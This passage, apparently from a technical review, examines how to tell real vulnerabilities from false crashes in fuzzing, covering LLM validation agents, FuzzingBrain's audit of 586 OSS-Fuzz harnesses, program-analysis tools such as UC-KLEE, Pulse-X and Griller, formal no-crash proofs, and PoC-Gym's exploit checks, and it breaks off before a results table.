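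This makes the reasoning easier to check than a single verdict, but each step can still go wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a string-copying function with two callers, A and B. Caller A rejects strings longer than 256 characters, so the validator treats "the input is too long" as contradicted. They cite no such check in caller B. If B passes longer strings, the bug is real whatever A does. A's limit also has to match the size of the destination, because a 256-character string takes up 257 bytes in C, including the zero byte that ends it.

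VulAgent analyzed search_make_new, a function in the networking library libevent that builds a host name by adding a search domain to a base name. VulTrial, an earlier system in which several agents argue about a suspected flaw as if in court, had reported five vulnerabilities in this function. One was an overflow that an attacker could supposedly cause by controlling the length of the search domain. But the function includes this length when it calculates how much memory to allocate, so the copy fits. The length comes from a list that libevent builds internally, and VulAgent's validator rejected the idea that an attacker controls the pointers to this list. VulAgent correctly reported no vulnerability.

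The case shows only half of what a validator has to do, because the function is the repaired version of one that had an out-of-bounds read. The repaired function returns immediately if the base name is empty. Without that check, the next step would read the byte before the start of the name, much as GetRoot did with its one-byte buffer. Wang and colleagues don't show what VulAgent concluded about the vulnerable version.

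Their wider results suggest that the validator rejects many real vulnerabilities. In one experiment, they gave three methods the correct type of flaw and the same surrounding code, so that only the final judgement differed. The test set consisted of pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The published percentages correspond to these counts for 83 pairs:

| Method | False alarms on 83 repaired functions | Vulnerabilities found in 83 vulnerable functions |
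|---|---|---|
| One direct question to the model | 41 | 61 |
| VulTrial | 33 | 48 |
| VulAgent | 17 | 36 |

Compared with the direct question, VulAgent's validation removed 24 false alarms but also lost 25 real vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy hardly changed, but this is because the two effects cancel out. The trade may be good for someone who wants to avoid bothering maintainers, but it is bad for someone who wants to find every serious flaw. The researchers warn that the validator may hide real vulnerabilities when it lacks information about the rest of the project.

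### Agents that filter static-analysis alerts

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested agents on alerts from static-analysis tools, which look for dangerous patterns in code without running it. These tools often warn that outside data reaches a dangerous operation when it can't. Checking such a warning resembles checking whether a function's real callers can trigger a crash. The largest test used a collection of small Java programs with known answers. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in an agent framework called SWE-agent, reduced the share of safe programs with a false alarm from 98.3% to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it judged, or 22%.

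The agent's error rate varied widely by type of vulnerability. It dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injection vulnerabilities, 2.4% of the command injection vulnerabilities, and 84.5% of those involving weak hashing algorithms. So it was good at following data through these short programs but often wrong about what counts as a security problem. Crash validation needs both abilities, and data is harder to follow through the longer chains of callers in a large C project.

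Models also differed in how readily they dismissed alerts. On a sample from real Java projects, labelled mostly by one person, GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework dismissed 28 of 30 false alerts but also 12 of 18 correct ones. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed only 12 of 31 false alerts and none of the 19 correct ones. GPT-5 would look far better than DeepSeek Chat if they were judged only by the false alerts they dismissed, which is how the OSS-Fuzz-Gen experiment measured success.

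In the most encouraging result, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 checked 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, all based on code newer than the model's training data. It recognised 21 of the 22 false alerts and dismissed only one of the 28 correct ones. However, some alerts concerned minor matters such as unused variables, and a correct alert may give an attacker nothing to exploit. The result therefore shows that an agent can check a claim about code accurately, which is easier than showing that no attacker can reach a crash.

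The same test also indicates why agents need to explore the code themselves. When Xiong and Zhang prevented the agent from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mostly because it could no longer reach a verdict. When they instead put all the files the agent had used into a single prompt, the model recognised only eight of the 22 false alerts, the same number as with the flagged file alone. This supports the design of the Crash Validation Agent, which searches for callers step by step. The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may follow long chains of callers more reliably.

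Xiong and Zhang recommend using such agents to advise people rather than to suppress alerts automatically. For OSS-Fuzz-Gen, that would mean keeping each rejected crash with the code the agent cited, so that a developer can check the reason or reopen the case when a caller changes. Amusuo and colleagues found that the agent's analyses contained useful evidence even when its verdicts disagreed. They also suggest building the complete program and searching for an input at an entry point that causes the crash, a stronger test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

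## FuzzingBrain: auditing 586 harnesses for broken API contracts

The checks added to OSS-Fuzz-Gen evaluate a crash after it has happened. On 30 April 2026 FuzzingBrain (2026), a project at Texas A&M University, published rules for judging a harness from its source code and tested them on harnesses that OSS-Fuzz already runs. Sheng followed in May with a longer paper and a harness generator, QuartetFuzz, built on the same rules. The response from maintainers motivated this work. When the team asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about collaborating on AI-generated harnesses, more than half never replied, and the main worry among those who did was false reports from earlier automated tools.

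### Four rules for a correct harness

1. The harness has no bugs of its own. It frees what it allocates, carries nothing over from one input to the next, and passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library instead of constants.
2. It obeys the library's API contract.
3. It respects the public boundary, which means that it enters the library through functions that outside programs can call.
4. Its target lies on a real attack surface. The function has to lead to code that copies, allocates or frees memory, because fuzzing a logging helper would only waste time.

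The first two rules have eight sub-checks each. An agent tests most of them by writing an input that should expose the suspected mistake, then running the harness under a debugger or a sanitizer. Four of the contract checks matter most for false crashes:

| Sub-check | What the harness must do | How the agent tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation order | Make every required setup call before the target call | Sets debugger breakpoints and looks for a target call without its setup |
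| Parameter construction | Give each argument the right type, range, owner and lifetime | Tries to make the harness pass invalid values, and watches for an ASan report |
| Object lifetime | Create, configure, use and destroy each object in that order | Sets breakpoints and looks for a missing step |
| Paired calls | Make calls that belong together, and never combine calls that exclude each other | Reads the source code |

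An ASan report during such a test could also come from a bug in the library, so a language model decides whether the library or the harness is at fault. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's Crash Analyzer makes the same decision and often gets it wrong. QuartetFuzz's model has more information, because another agent has already written down the contract, which is much like OSS-Fuzz-Gen's constraints, and cited a file and line number for each claim.

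For createFromRules, a function in the Unicode library ICU, the agent recorded that the caller must clear an error code first, check for failure before using the result, and delete the resulting object. A harness that followed these rules still crashed, because ICU's clean-up code freed pointers that ICU had never initialised. The fault therefore had to be in ICU, and its developers fixed it.

When Sheng removed the contract reports from QuartetFuzz, the number of harnesses that built and ran some of the library's code fell from 96 to 83 out of 100. This result doesn't show how many false crashes the reports prevent.

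### How the library gets the blame

Suppose a harness creates a 16-byte buffer but passes 64 as its length to a library function. The function relies on that length, as its contract allows, and ASan stops the program inside the library when the function accesses the seventeenth byte.

ASan also shows that the harness created the buffer, but harnesses create buffers in genuine findings too. If the harness had correctly passed a length of 16 and the library had written 64 bytes anyway, the report would look much the same. The two cases differ in the length the harness passed, and ASan's stack trace doesn't include argument values.

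Sheng's formal version of the first rule can't distinguish them either. It runs the harness normally, with all inputs in a single process, and then replays only the library calls for each input, with the same arguments, in a fresh process. If the harness crashes but no replay does, the harness is at fault. This catches a harness that leaves old data behind between inputs. In the buffer example, however, the replay also passes 64 and crashes, so the formula doesn't flag the harness. Sheng acknowledges that the formula misses faults passed on through arguments, and relies on reading the source code to find them.

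### Repeating the crash through public functions

Under the third rule, a crash counts only if it also happens at the same place in a program that calls the library's public functions as their contract requires. FuzzingBrain's counter-example is the direct call to png_handle_IHDR in the image library libpng. When a program opens a PNG file, libpng's public functions allocate a reader structure, check the file's signature, and read the length and type of the header block before they call png_handle_IHDR. An attacker controls the bytes of the PNG file but can't make libpng skip those steps, so a crash that depends on skipping them doesn't count.

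The rule doesn't ban internal functions. A harness may call one if somebody shows that the same crash occurs from the public side.

FuzzingBrain applies the test in two steps. It first replays the crashing input several times and requires the same top lines in the stack trace each time. It then requires the crash to recur outside the harness, either in the library's own command-line tool or in a program of about 30 lines that includes only the library's public headers. The command-line tool gives stronger evidence, because the library's developers wrote it and it usually reads an ordinary file. A short program can still break the contract through public functions alone, as happened with the double free in libGEOS. A model that misread the contract when it wrote the harness may also make the same mistake in the short program.

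In FlexBuffers, a better-designed test turned a doubtful crash into a clear bug. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harness had passed GetRoot a one-byte buffer without verifying it. FuzzingBrain's policy for the FlatBuffers project treats unverified data as the caller's responsibility, so its proof of concept called VerifyBuffer first, which is all the library offers callers to make the data safe. The library's ToString function still read past the end of the verified buffer. A maintainer confirmed the bug within days and proposed a stricter check.

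Deciding whether an internal call is legitimate takes knowledge of the project. According to FuzzingBrain, a general-purpose language model tends to reject anything that looks internal and gives a different reason on each run, so a senior reviewer decides borderline cases under the third and fourth rules. Sheng describes a more automatic process for QuartetFuzz. The generator searches the call graph for a public function that leads to the target, though finding one shows only that a path exists. If it finds none, it picks an internal function and a language model judges whether that choice respects the boundary.

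### What the audit found

The team chose 70 popular, actively maintained C and C++ projects and collected 586 of their harnesses from OSS-Fuzz. Most came from the projects' own developers, who may have good reasons to call internal functions, so the audit covered only the first two rules.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each harness and the library's headers, and had to cite a file and line for every suspected violation. It then tried to trigger the fault and repair the harness. The team ran the original and repaired harnesses for 60 seconds each, with ASan and a second sanitizer that detects memory leaks. The team submitted a repair only if it covered at least as much code as the original. After five attempts without such a repair, the agent dropped the case as a false alarm. The audit cost about $720.

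The audit found 53 violations in 28 projects, or about one for every 11 harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them and had merged fixes for 35 by the time of Sheng's paper. The team withdrew another report, about the elfutils library, after a maintainer pointed out that the functions already handled null pointers safely.

The high confirmation rate is good evidence that the agent's findings were mostly real, since people outside the team judged them. It doesn't show how many violations the agent missed, and FuzzingBrain warns that a harness with no findings may still be faulty. The coverage condition may also have hidden some violations. A harness that passes invalid values can reach error-handling code that a correct one never enters, so a proper repair can lower coverage. The agent would have dropped these cases, even though such harnesses are especially likely to cause false crashes.

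API contracts were also a smaller part of the problem than the team's emphasis on them suggests. The paper's list of projects shows 18 violations of the contract and 43 of the harness's own logic, with some findings counted under both, although Sheng calls contract violations the dominant failure in both human-written and generated harnesses. The division depends partly on labelling, because misused lengths and freed objects can fall under either rule.

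Fourteen of the 53 violations caused false crashes, which stopped after the repairs. For example:

- a harness for the JavaScript engine njs kept data from one input to the next;
- two harnesses for OpenVPN reported memory leaks that were their own;
- a libpng harness called the library's functions in the wrong order.

The audit shows that 14 harnesses could produce a false crash, but nobody knows how many false reports would have followed. FuzzingBrain describes these as 14 false reports that never reached maintainers, which is a guess because the harnesses had already been running on OSS-Fuzz, many of them for years.

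### Harness errors that hide real bugs

A faulty harness can also prevent a crash that should happen. One harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes the YAML data format, was meant to parse the fuzzer's input into a series of events, write those events out as YAML, parse the result again and compare the two series. To save each event, it called a helper function that returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. The harness treated 1 as failure, so it jumped to the clean-up code after saving the first event. It never wrote any YAML or reached the comparison.

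FuzzingBrain estimates that about half of the harness's code had never run. Nothing looked wrong from outside, because the harness compiled, didn't crash and kept covering more of the parser. But a coverage report from Fuzz Introspector (2025), a tool that shows which code a harness reaches, showed that 814 of the 900 function calls in the harness and the library code it could reach had never run. The repair added one exclamation mark to reverse the check, and coverage in a 60-second run rose from 166 to 2,479 branches between blocks of code.

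Misunderstanding the same return-value convention left one harness testing almost nothing and had already caused false crashes in another. In libyaml's other harnesses, the function that receives the written YAML returned the wrong value for success, and one harness also ignored the resulting error. According to a discussion on the issue tracker of OSS-Fuzz (2024), this combination led to several wrong bug reports and a CVE entry, which libyaml's maintainers rejected.

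In the graphics library cairo, the cause was a true breach of the API contract. The harness used an ordinary image but made two calls that are valid only for PDF output. Cairo marked the image as faulty, so the later drawing call returned at once without running the code the harness was supposed to test. Deleting the two calls fixed the problem. A harness for tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages, skipped a required step and so never reached a memory leak in the library.

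The audit's best-known discovery was a read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method. A harness had been calling the library's functions in the wrong order, so it never ran any encryption code. The fuzzer found the bug seconds after the team corrected the order. The bug was more than 25 years old, and OpenSSL has fixed it.

The repair shows that a contract violation can hide a flaw for a long time, but the flaw seems hard to exploit. According to FuzzingBrain, OpenSSL failed to check num, the current position within an eight-byte block, in two of DES's operating modes. Applications normally start num at zero and let OpenSSL update it, so an attacker would probably need an unusual application that takes num from outside data. FuzzingBrain's campaign update lists the bug as low severity, but Sheng estimates its severity in the paper at 7.5 out of 10 (high).

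### Harnesses generated under the rules

In mid-April 2026 the team began generating harnesses for the Chromium browser and the libraries it depends on. This time the system applied the rules in reverse order, first choosing a target on the attack surface, then looking for a public entry point, researching the contract, and finally writing the code. In two weeks it produced 472 harnesses for 58 libraries. FuzzingBrain sent maintainers 30 reports. They had fixed 7, confirmed 9 and rejected 3, and had not yet answered the other 11.

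The team dropped another 52 candidates before reporting. Some crashes didn't recur reliably, some duplicated an earlier finding, and others came from harness errors that the previous checks had missed. Without separate counts for each group, the total of 52 doesn't show how many false confirmations the rules prevented.

FuzzingBrain attributes all three rejections to misunderstandings of a project's threat model. Its example is V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, which can start from a saved snapshot of its memory. A manipulated snapshot made V8 use memory it had already freed. The proof of concept used a public function and passed all four rules, but V8's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a malicious snapshot. FuzzingBrain now keeps a file for each library that lists what its maintainers treat as trusted. Every entry must cite the project's own documents or a statement by a maintainer.

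FuzzingBrain also gives a false-positive rate below 5% across all its reports. In the Chromium work, maintainers had rejected 3 of 30 reports (10%), or 16% of the 19 they had answered. The overall totals published on the same day list 103 reports, with 70 confirmed and the other 33 still in progress, so these totals include no rejections.

The "confirmed" reports also include more than vulnerabilities. One is a crash in FlatBuffers' reflection code, although FuzzingBrain's notes record the verdict on it as "NO_VULNERABILITY". The code assumes that the description of the data format comes from a trusted source. The fixed reports are not all separate discoveries, either. Three of them concerned the same mistake in three parsers of openscreen, Chromium's code for casting to other devices, and the developers corrected all three in one change.

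Sheng's paper gives newer figures for a different set of 23 projects, including some in Java and JavaScript. QuartetFuzz generated 115 harnesses, which produced 81 crashes. Its triage attributed 44 to the harness and 37 to the library. The team found five more bugs by giving some harnesses better starting inputs, bringing the total to 42 reports. Maintainers had fixed 20, confirmed 9 and rejected 2, and 11 were pending. Several bugs appear in both the paper and the Chromium results, so adding the two totals would count those bugs twice.

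Maintainers rejected 4.8% of all the paper's reports, or 6.5% of those they answered, which is a good result for them. But more than half of the crashes still came from faulty harnesses, even though the agents had researched the API contract beforehand, so the low rejection rate also depends on triage after the crashes. As with OSS-Fuzz-Gen's validation agent, nobody has reported how many of the 44 crashes attributed to harnesses during triage may be real bugs.

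It is also unclear whether reading the source code is necessary for such a low rate. Sherman and Nagy's generator, OGHarn, keeps a harness only if it compiles, passes trial runs and reaches new code. It found 41 bugs in 20 libraries, and developers confirmed all of them. FuzzingBrain argues that compiling and surviving a short run are not enough, and the libyaml harness supports this because it passed both tests but never ran its main target. No experiment has compared the false-crash rates of OGHarn and QuartetFuzz on the same libraries.

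### Where the 94% figure comes from

FuzzingBrain's post says that earlier work measured false-positive rates as high as 94%, but doesn't name the work. Sheng's paper traces the number to NEXZZER, a fuzzer tested on 18 libraries in *Automatic Library Fuzzing through API Relation Evolvement* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). NEXZZER combines library calls in many orders, learns from the resulting crashes which orders and values are invalid, and discards crashes that match its rules for API misuse, all without a language model.

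NEXZZER produced 7,291 crashes and discarded 6,851 of them, or 93.96%. Lin and colleagues checked every discarded crash by hand and found that all came from misuse. Of the 440 that remained, 413 also came from misuse and 27 were real vulnerabilities.

The 94% is therefore the share of crashes that NEXZZER's filter removed, although Sheng's comparison table lists it as the tool's false-positive rate. Of the 440 crashes left for people to examine, 413 (93.9%) were false positives, so the two rates are almost the same by coincidence. Before filtering, 99.6% of the crashes were misuse.

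The table compares NEXZZER's 94% with QuartetFuzz's 4.8%, but the 4.8% counts only reports that maintainers rejected after the team had removed the crashes it considered false. A fairer comparison would use QuartetFuzz's crashes before any filtering, 54% of which were attributed to the harness in its own triage.

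## Program analysis: finding a path from the entry point, or proving there is none

OSS-Fuzz-Gen's validation agent reads the code around a crash and gives an opinion, which can change from one run to the next. Program analysis is meant to calculate the answer instead, but it runs into the same difficulty. A function on its own could receive any arguments, and a tool that checks all of them reports many errors that can't happen in the complete program.

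### Starting in the middle of a program

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. When it reaches a test such as "is n greater than 31?", it follows both branches and records what must be true of n on each. At every risky operation, a constraint solver looks for values that fit the recorded conditions and also cause an error. Any values it finds give an input that triggers the bug.

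Exploring every path would in principle cover every input, but each test can double the number of paths. Thirty independent tests give more than a billion paths, and a loop can make the number infinite. Because of this path explosion, the tool usually runs out of time before it reaches code deep in the program.

Ramos and Engler (2015), in *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution*, describe UC-KLEE, which starts at any function the user picks, skipping the code that would run before it. It creates the function's arguments as the code uses them. For a function that sums a linked list of numbers, it starts with an undecided pointer. When the code tests whether the pointer is null, UC-KLEE tries both possibilities. In the non-null case, it creates a list item when the code reads through the pointer, leaves that item's pointer to the next one undecided, and repeats the process. The user limits the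 list's length, since it could otherwise grow forever.

These inputs are "under-constrained" because they lack the function's preconditions. If a function needs a non-null pointer, UC-KLEE still tries null and reports the crash. The user can then write the missing precondition in a few lines of C, and Ramos and Engler found that even simple preconditions can suppress many false reports. The software company Galois later built a similar tool, and its *Under-Constrained Symbolic Execution with Crucible* calls the ability to start at any function both the method's greatest strength and its fundamental limitation.

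Missing preconditions don't matter when the tool finds no error. If C, the set of calls that crash the function, is empty, then no call an attacker can produce will crash it. UC-KLEE examined over 20,000 functions from the DNS server BIND, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. It found 67 new bugs and showed that 4,088 functions never use uninitialised data. Such guarantees hold only up to the chosen input size and for one compiled build. They also assume that no two pointers in the input point to the same object.

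### Errors that depend on the caller

An analyser that doesn't know a function's callers needs a rule for which errors to report. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, proposed reporting mainly manifest errors, which can occur whatever the caller does. A latent error needs a particular caller. Their example has two functions, which look like this in C:

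```
void deref(int *x) { *x = 10; }
void foo(void)     { deref(NULL); }
```

The function deref writes to the address it receives, and its error is latent because it crashes only if the caller passes a bad address. The function foo itself passes the null pointer. No caller can prevent that crash, so the error in foo is manifest.

Their analyser, Pulse-X, summarises an error in a function f as [p] f [er: q]. This means that f can reach every error state described by q from some starting state described by p. The error is manifest if

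∀s ∃s′: (s, s′) ∈ ⟦f⟧er and s′ ⊨ q ∗ true

Here s is the program's state when f starts, and ⟦f⟧er is the set of all pairs of states such that f can start in the first state and stop with an error in the second. "q ∗ true" means that q describes part of the memory and the rest can hold anything. An error passes the test if, from every starting state, f has at least one run that ends in it. The error in deref fails the test because deref has no such run when x points to valid memory.

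A function that requests memory and uses it without checking whether the request succeeded has a manifest error, because any call has at least one possible run in which the request fails. Most calls will still work, though, and an attacker may have no way to make the request fail.

Le and colleagues prove that if a function in a complete program has a manifest error, either the function is dead code or the program can reach an error from main, the function where a C program starts. This result rules out false confirmations in which real callers never supply the bad arguments. It doesn't show that an attacker controls the path, since the program might run the function only on an administrator's command.

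A latent error, such as the copying function's overflow in the 32-byte buffer example, can become manifest further up the call chain. If the caller's limit is 40 and the analyser assumes that a packet can contain anything, the error is manifest in the caller. If the limit is 31, that caller cannot trigger the overflow. The analyser can reuse its summary of the copying function for every new caller.

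On OpenSSL 1.0.1h, an old version, Pulse-X found 306 issues but reported only 26. OpenSSL's developers later fixed 19 of these and left 3 unfixed, and the functions containing the other 4 no longer exist. A related tool at Meta uses a slightly looser rule, and developers there fixed over 80% of the bugs it reported. The looser rule is useful because the strict one misses some obvious mistakes, such as a function that frees a pointer and then writes through it. Pulse-X's summary of that error requires the pointer to point to allocated memory when the function starts, which counts as a condition on the caller.

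One report on a newer OpenSSL version shows how easily people can mistake which function a call reaches. Pulse-X found that a function used the result of app_malloc, a helper that requests memory, without checking it. A maintainer called this a false positive, saying that app_malloc stops the program when memory runs out. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the error trace led to the one that didn't stop the program. The maintainer then accepted the report and corrected that function. It was in the project's test directory, though, so the crash may have affected only test programs.

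The logic behind Pulse-X can also certify individual reports from AI agents. *Mizzle* (2026) takes this approach because nobody can prove that a language model never raises a false alarm, but a person or tool can prove that a particular bug is real. It handles a large part of OCaml, including bugs that appear only when concurrent parts of a program run in a certain order, but C and C++ would need their own logic.

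### Tracing a crash back to main

Muralee and colleagues use a reactive approach, first fuzzing a function to crash it and then checking whether its callers allow that crash. Their tool, Griller, prioritises functions for fuzzing by scoring signs of risky code, such as pointer arithmetic and deeply nested conditions. It raises the score if the function's arguments are simple to generate. Of 39 functions with known vulnerabilities, Griller gave 21 high priority and 6 low priority.

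Griller then builds arguments from the function's types. In the add_elem example, the function declares its first argument as a bare memory address but later uses it as a record. Griller detects this and allocates a record. It also detects that another argument gives the length of a buffer, and makes the buffer that long. The same approach would give LibRaw's crxDecodePlane an image structure instead of random bytes. But types don't capture every precondition, so the sizes inside that structure could still be inconsistent.

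When the fuzzer finds a crash, Griller repeats the run symbolically to work out the condition that caused it. It then fuzzes each caller to find runs that reach the call, records what the caller passes, and substitutes these values into the crash condition. Muralee and colleagues call this constraint stitching.

For add_elem, one crash condition is size < length, where size is the space in the new buffer and length is the number of bytes to copy. For an "update" request, the caller uses the same number, sz, for both, so the condition becomes sz < sz, which is impossible. For a "new" request, the length is always 3, so the condition becomes sz < 3. The next function up reads sz bytes from the network and continues only if sz > 0. The crash is feasible because sz can be 1 or 2, which satisfy both conditions.

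Muralee and colleagues tested Griller on 48 known vulnerabilities in five projects and told it which functions contained them. It crashed the right code for 37 vulnerabilities and confirmed 28. AFGen, a harness generator that copies surrounding code from the program, had found 33 of the 48 according to its own paper, but Griller found four that AFGen missed. The reliability of Griller's reports depended on how far it could trace the crash:

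| How far Griller traced the crash | Real vulnerabilities | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| To main | 15 | 0 |
| Part of the way | 13 | 6 |

All six false positives were feasible up to the point where the tracing stopped, but a function higher up ruled them out. Fifteen correct results out of 15 are encouraging, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. Every function in the test also contained a real vulnerability, while an agent working through a new codebase would mostly examine functions that don't. The test therefore gives little evidence of how many false crashes Griller would report there.

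Griller never triggered 11 of the 48 vulnerabilities and failed to trace another 9 all the way up through their callers. Its fuzzer has to find inputs that lead through each caller, and random bytes rarely form a valid file. In the image program ffjpeg, main loads a JPEG file and passes the result to jfif_decode. The fuzzer produced mostly malformed files, for which the loader returns a null pointer, and jfif_decode stops immediately when it receives one. The recorded conditions therefore contradicted the crash, even though a valid file could have caused it.

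When Griller reports that a crash is impossible, the result covers only the paths its fuzzer took. Muralee and colleagues checked 100 such results and found no mistakes in the stitching, but their check can't reveal paths the fuzzer missed.

A crash that Griller traces to main isn't yet a finished proof of concept. The tool shows that the combined conditions have a solution, but it can't reliably turn that solution into a file or network message to feed to the program. The conditions may also omit details about arrays that pass through several functions.

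Griller also found six new vulnerabilities in three programs that had no harnesses, and developers have patched four of them. One was in pacman, the package manager of Arch Linux. A function reads the length of a file name from a pipe, adds 1 and allocates that much memory. If the length is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 0, and the program tries to read an enormous name into a zero-byte buffer. The function belongs to pacman's sandbox code, so an attacker would probably first have to take over the process at the other end of the pipe. Whether that counts as an attack depends on the project's threat model.

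### Calls that the source code doesn't name

Tracing callers requires a complete call graph, which is hard to build for C programs because many calls are indirect. An indirect call goes through a variable holding a function's address, so the calling line doesn't show which function will run.

Griller assumes that an indirect call could lead to any function whose address the program uses somewhere and whose argument and return types match the call. This assumption increased the number of calls in its call graph from 128 to 165 of the 166 needed to trace the known vulnerabilities. A tool that ignored indirect calls could easily wrongly declare a vulnerable function unreachable. However, matching by type also adds calls that never happen, and each one gives the tool more paths to examine.

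Pulse-X had a similar problem with OpenSSL, which allocates memory through a function pointer set at run time. Le and colleagues had to specify by hand that calls through this pointer behave like the standard malloc function.

All of these tools also limit path explosion by skipping some code or paths. UC-KLEE skips the code before the function, Pulse-X follows a limited number of paths and loop repetitions, and Griller examines only the paths its fuzzer finds. These tools can find many bugs, but ruling out a crash in a whole program requires a different method.

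### Proving that an entry point can't crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published mathematical proofs about 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. For these libraries, Claude wrote the proofs and a computer checked them.

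The proofs cover 239 fuzzing entry points and address whether the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The Russian news site OpenNET reports that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The proofs fill about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

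A fuzzer can run for years and try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A proof can cover all of them without checking each path separately, by establishing facts that stay true however many times a loop repeats.

The proof establishes that no call a harness can cause inside the library with an input under 64 MB will crash. An agent may still crash one of the library's internal functions with arguments it chose itself. If the proof covers every call that an attacker can produce, that crash is a false confirmation, and the maintainer can reject it without reviewing the callers. If somebody crashed the same build through the same entry point with a file under 64 MB, there would have to be an error in the proof checker or in the mathematical model of the computer.

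The proof doesn't cover attacker calls outside H. The harness may omit some of the library's public functions or never turn on an option that applications use. A harness that does less is generally easier to prove safe. The faulty libyaml harness that FuzzingBrain repaired is an extreme case, since it stopped before it wrote any YAML. A proof about it could have been correct without covering the code that writes YAML.

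If a harness breaks the API contract, the proof fails because a crashing input exists, and someone has to decide whether to repair the harness or the library. OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat that received a CVE number.

At the rate FuzzingBrain found in its audit, 239 harnesses would contain about 22 violations. Attempting a proof should expose the violations that cause crashes, but a harness that only skips code would pass.

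Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that any checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove. Since these specifications come from fuzz tests, the quality of the harness matters even more than it does in fuzzing.

The proofs also apply to particular builds for RISC-V, a type of processor that is simpler to model than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody needs to trust the compiler. But compiling the same library for x86, or with different options, produces a different program that the proofs don't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a complete x86 Linux program, which the two companies involved believe is the first of its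 kind.

Bugs can also occur in unverified software that a proof depends on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean, another proof language. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. A proof about a program's machine code can include this code, but it still relies on a model of the processor and the operating system.

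### Should projects fix errors that nobody can trigger today?

The main argument for fixing latent errors is that a future caller may expose them, as when a developer raises the limit in the buffer example. A size check in the copying function would protect every caller, including future ones. For public library functions, many future callers will be in other people's programs.

Fixing the error can also take less work than proving that it is unreachable. Adding one comparison takes minutes, while ruling out a crash takes longer and can go wrong, as the OpenBSD bug and the ffjpeg example show.

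The reply is that these fixes are hardening, meaning changes that make future vulnerabilities less likely. If no attacker can cause the crash, users don't need an urgent update or a CVE entry. Fixing every latent error would also be a lot of work for little benefit. The reasoning behind the buffer check would also require a null-pointer test in deref and in almost every other C function that takes an address. Such tests can even make a faulty caller harder to find, if the function returns without reporting the bad data.

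Pulse-X's results on OpenSSL give some support to both sides. Le and colleagues examined the issues that the tool had found but not reported, and concluded that developers had left many of them alone and had no reason to fix them. For example, the function file_ctrl crashes if a caller passes a null pointer. But developers later fixed 7 of the 14 latent memory leaks that Pulse-X reported. A leak is rarely the caller's fault and is usually easy to fix. These results come from one project and are weak evidence about latent buffer overflows, which can be far more dangerous than null pointers if a caller exposes them.

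The two positions are compatible, because a maintainer can accept a patch and still refuse to call the bug a vulnerability. The most worthwhile fixes are probably those where a mistake would corrupt memory and the only protection is a check in a distant function. An agent that finds such an error should report it as a hardening issue and name the check that currently prevents the crash.

Another option is to leave the function unchanged and check whether later code changes make its crash reachable. UC-KLEE can run the old and new versions of a function on the same inputs and report only new crashes. Unwritten preconditions then matter much less, because an illegal argument usually crashes both versions. If a developer raised the limit in the buffer example to 40, the old caller would reject n = 33 and the new one would overflow the buffer, so the tool should report the overflow.

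Ramos and Engler checked more than 800 patches to BIND and OpenSSL this way. They found 12 bugs, including two that attackers could have used to crash OpenSSL, and verified that 115 patches introduced no new crashes within the tool's limits. The method doesn't work on a newly written caller, which has no older version to compare against, and a library's developers can't run it on programs they never see. A check inside the function protects against invalid calls in both cases.

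## PoC-Gym and Antiproof: requiring the attack to go through the real interface

Griller and similar tools calculate whether attacker input could reach a flaw. PoC-Gym and Antiproof, two systems from 2026, instead test this by having language models write attacks on the real software through the interface an attacker would use. Many of the flaws they target never cause a crash, so sanitizers don't report them, and each system needs its own way to check whether an attack succeeded.

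### How PoC-Gym decides that an attack worked

*I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested PoC-Gym on 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Some let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, and the others let an attacker inject system commands, program code, database queries or web-page scripts.

For each flaw, a language model reads the public description and the project's source code, then writes a goal and a check. For example, the goal might be to create a certain file by exploiting the flaw, and the check would test whether that file exists. In some runs, the prompt also includes a path through the code, which a model selects from the output of the static-analysis tool CodeQL. The path leads from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input.

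An agent then writes a single Java program, and PoC-Gym runs it with the vulnerable version of the project. The attack counts as successful if the program exits normally, prints a success marker and executes the sink. PoC-Gym checks the last condition with a tool that logs method calls. After a failure, PoC-Gym adds a short explanation to the prompt and the agent tries again, up to ten times.

The agent's program controls the first two conditions, since it sets its exit code and prints the marker. Only the sink condition is observed independently of that program, and PoC-Gym drops it in runs without a path.

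### Success rates before and after review

After the runs, Gezgin and colleagues compared each successful program's log with the flaw's true location, which the benchmark supplies. Each model had one run per flaw without a path and up to five with different paths. The table counts a flaw if at least one run succeeded.

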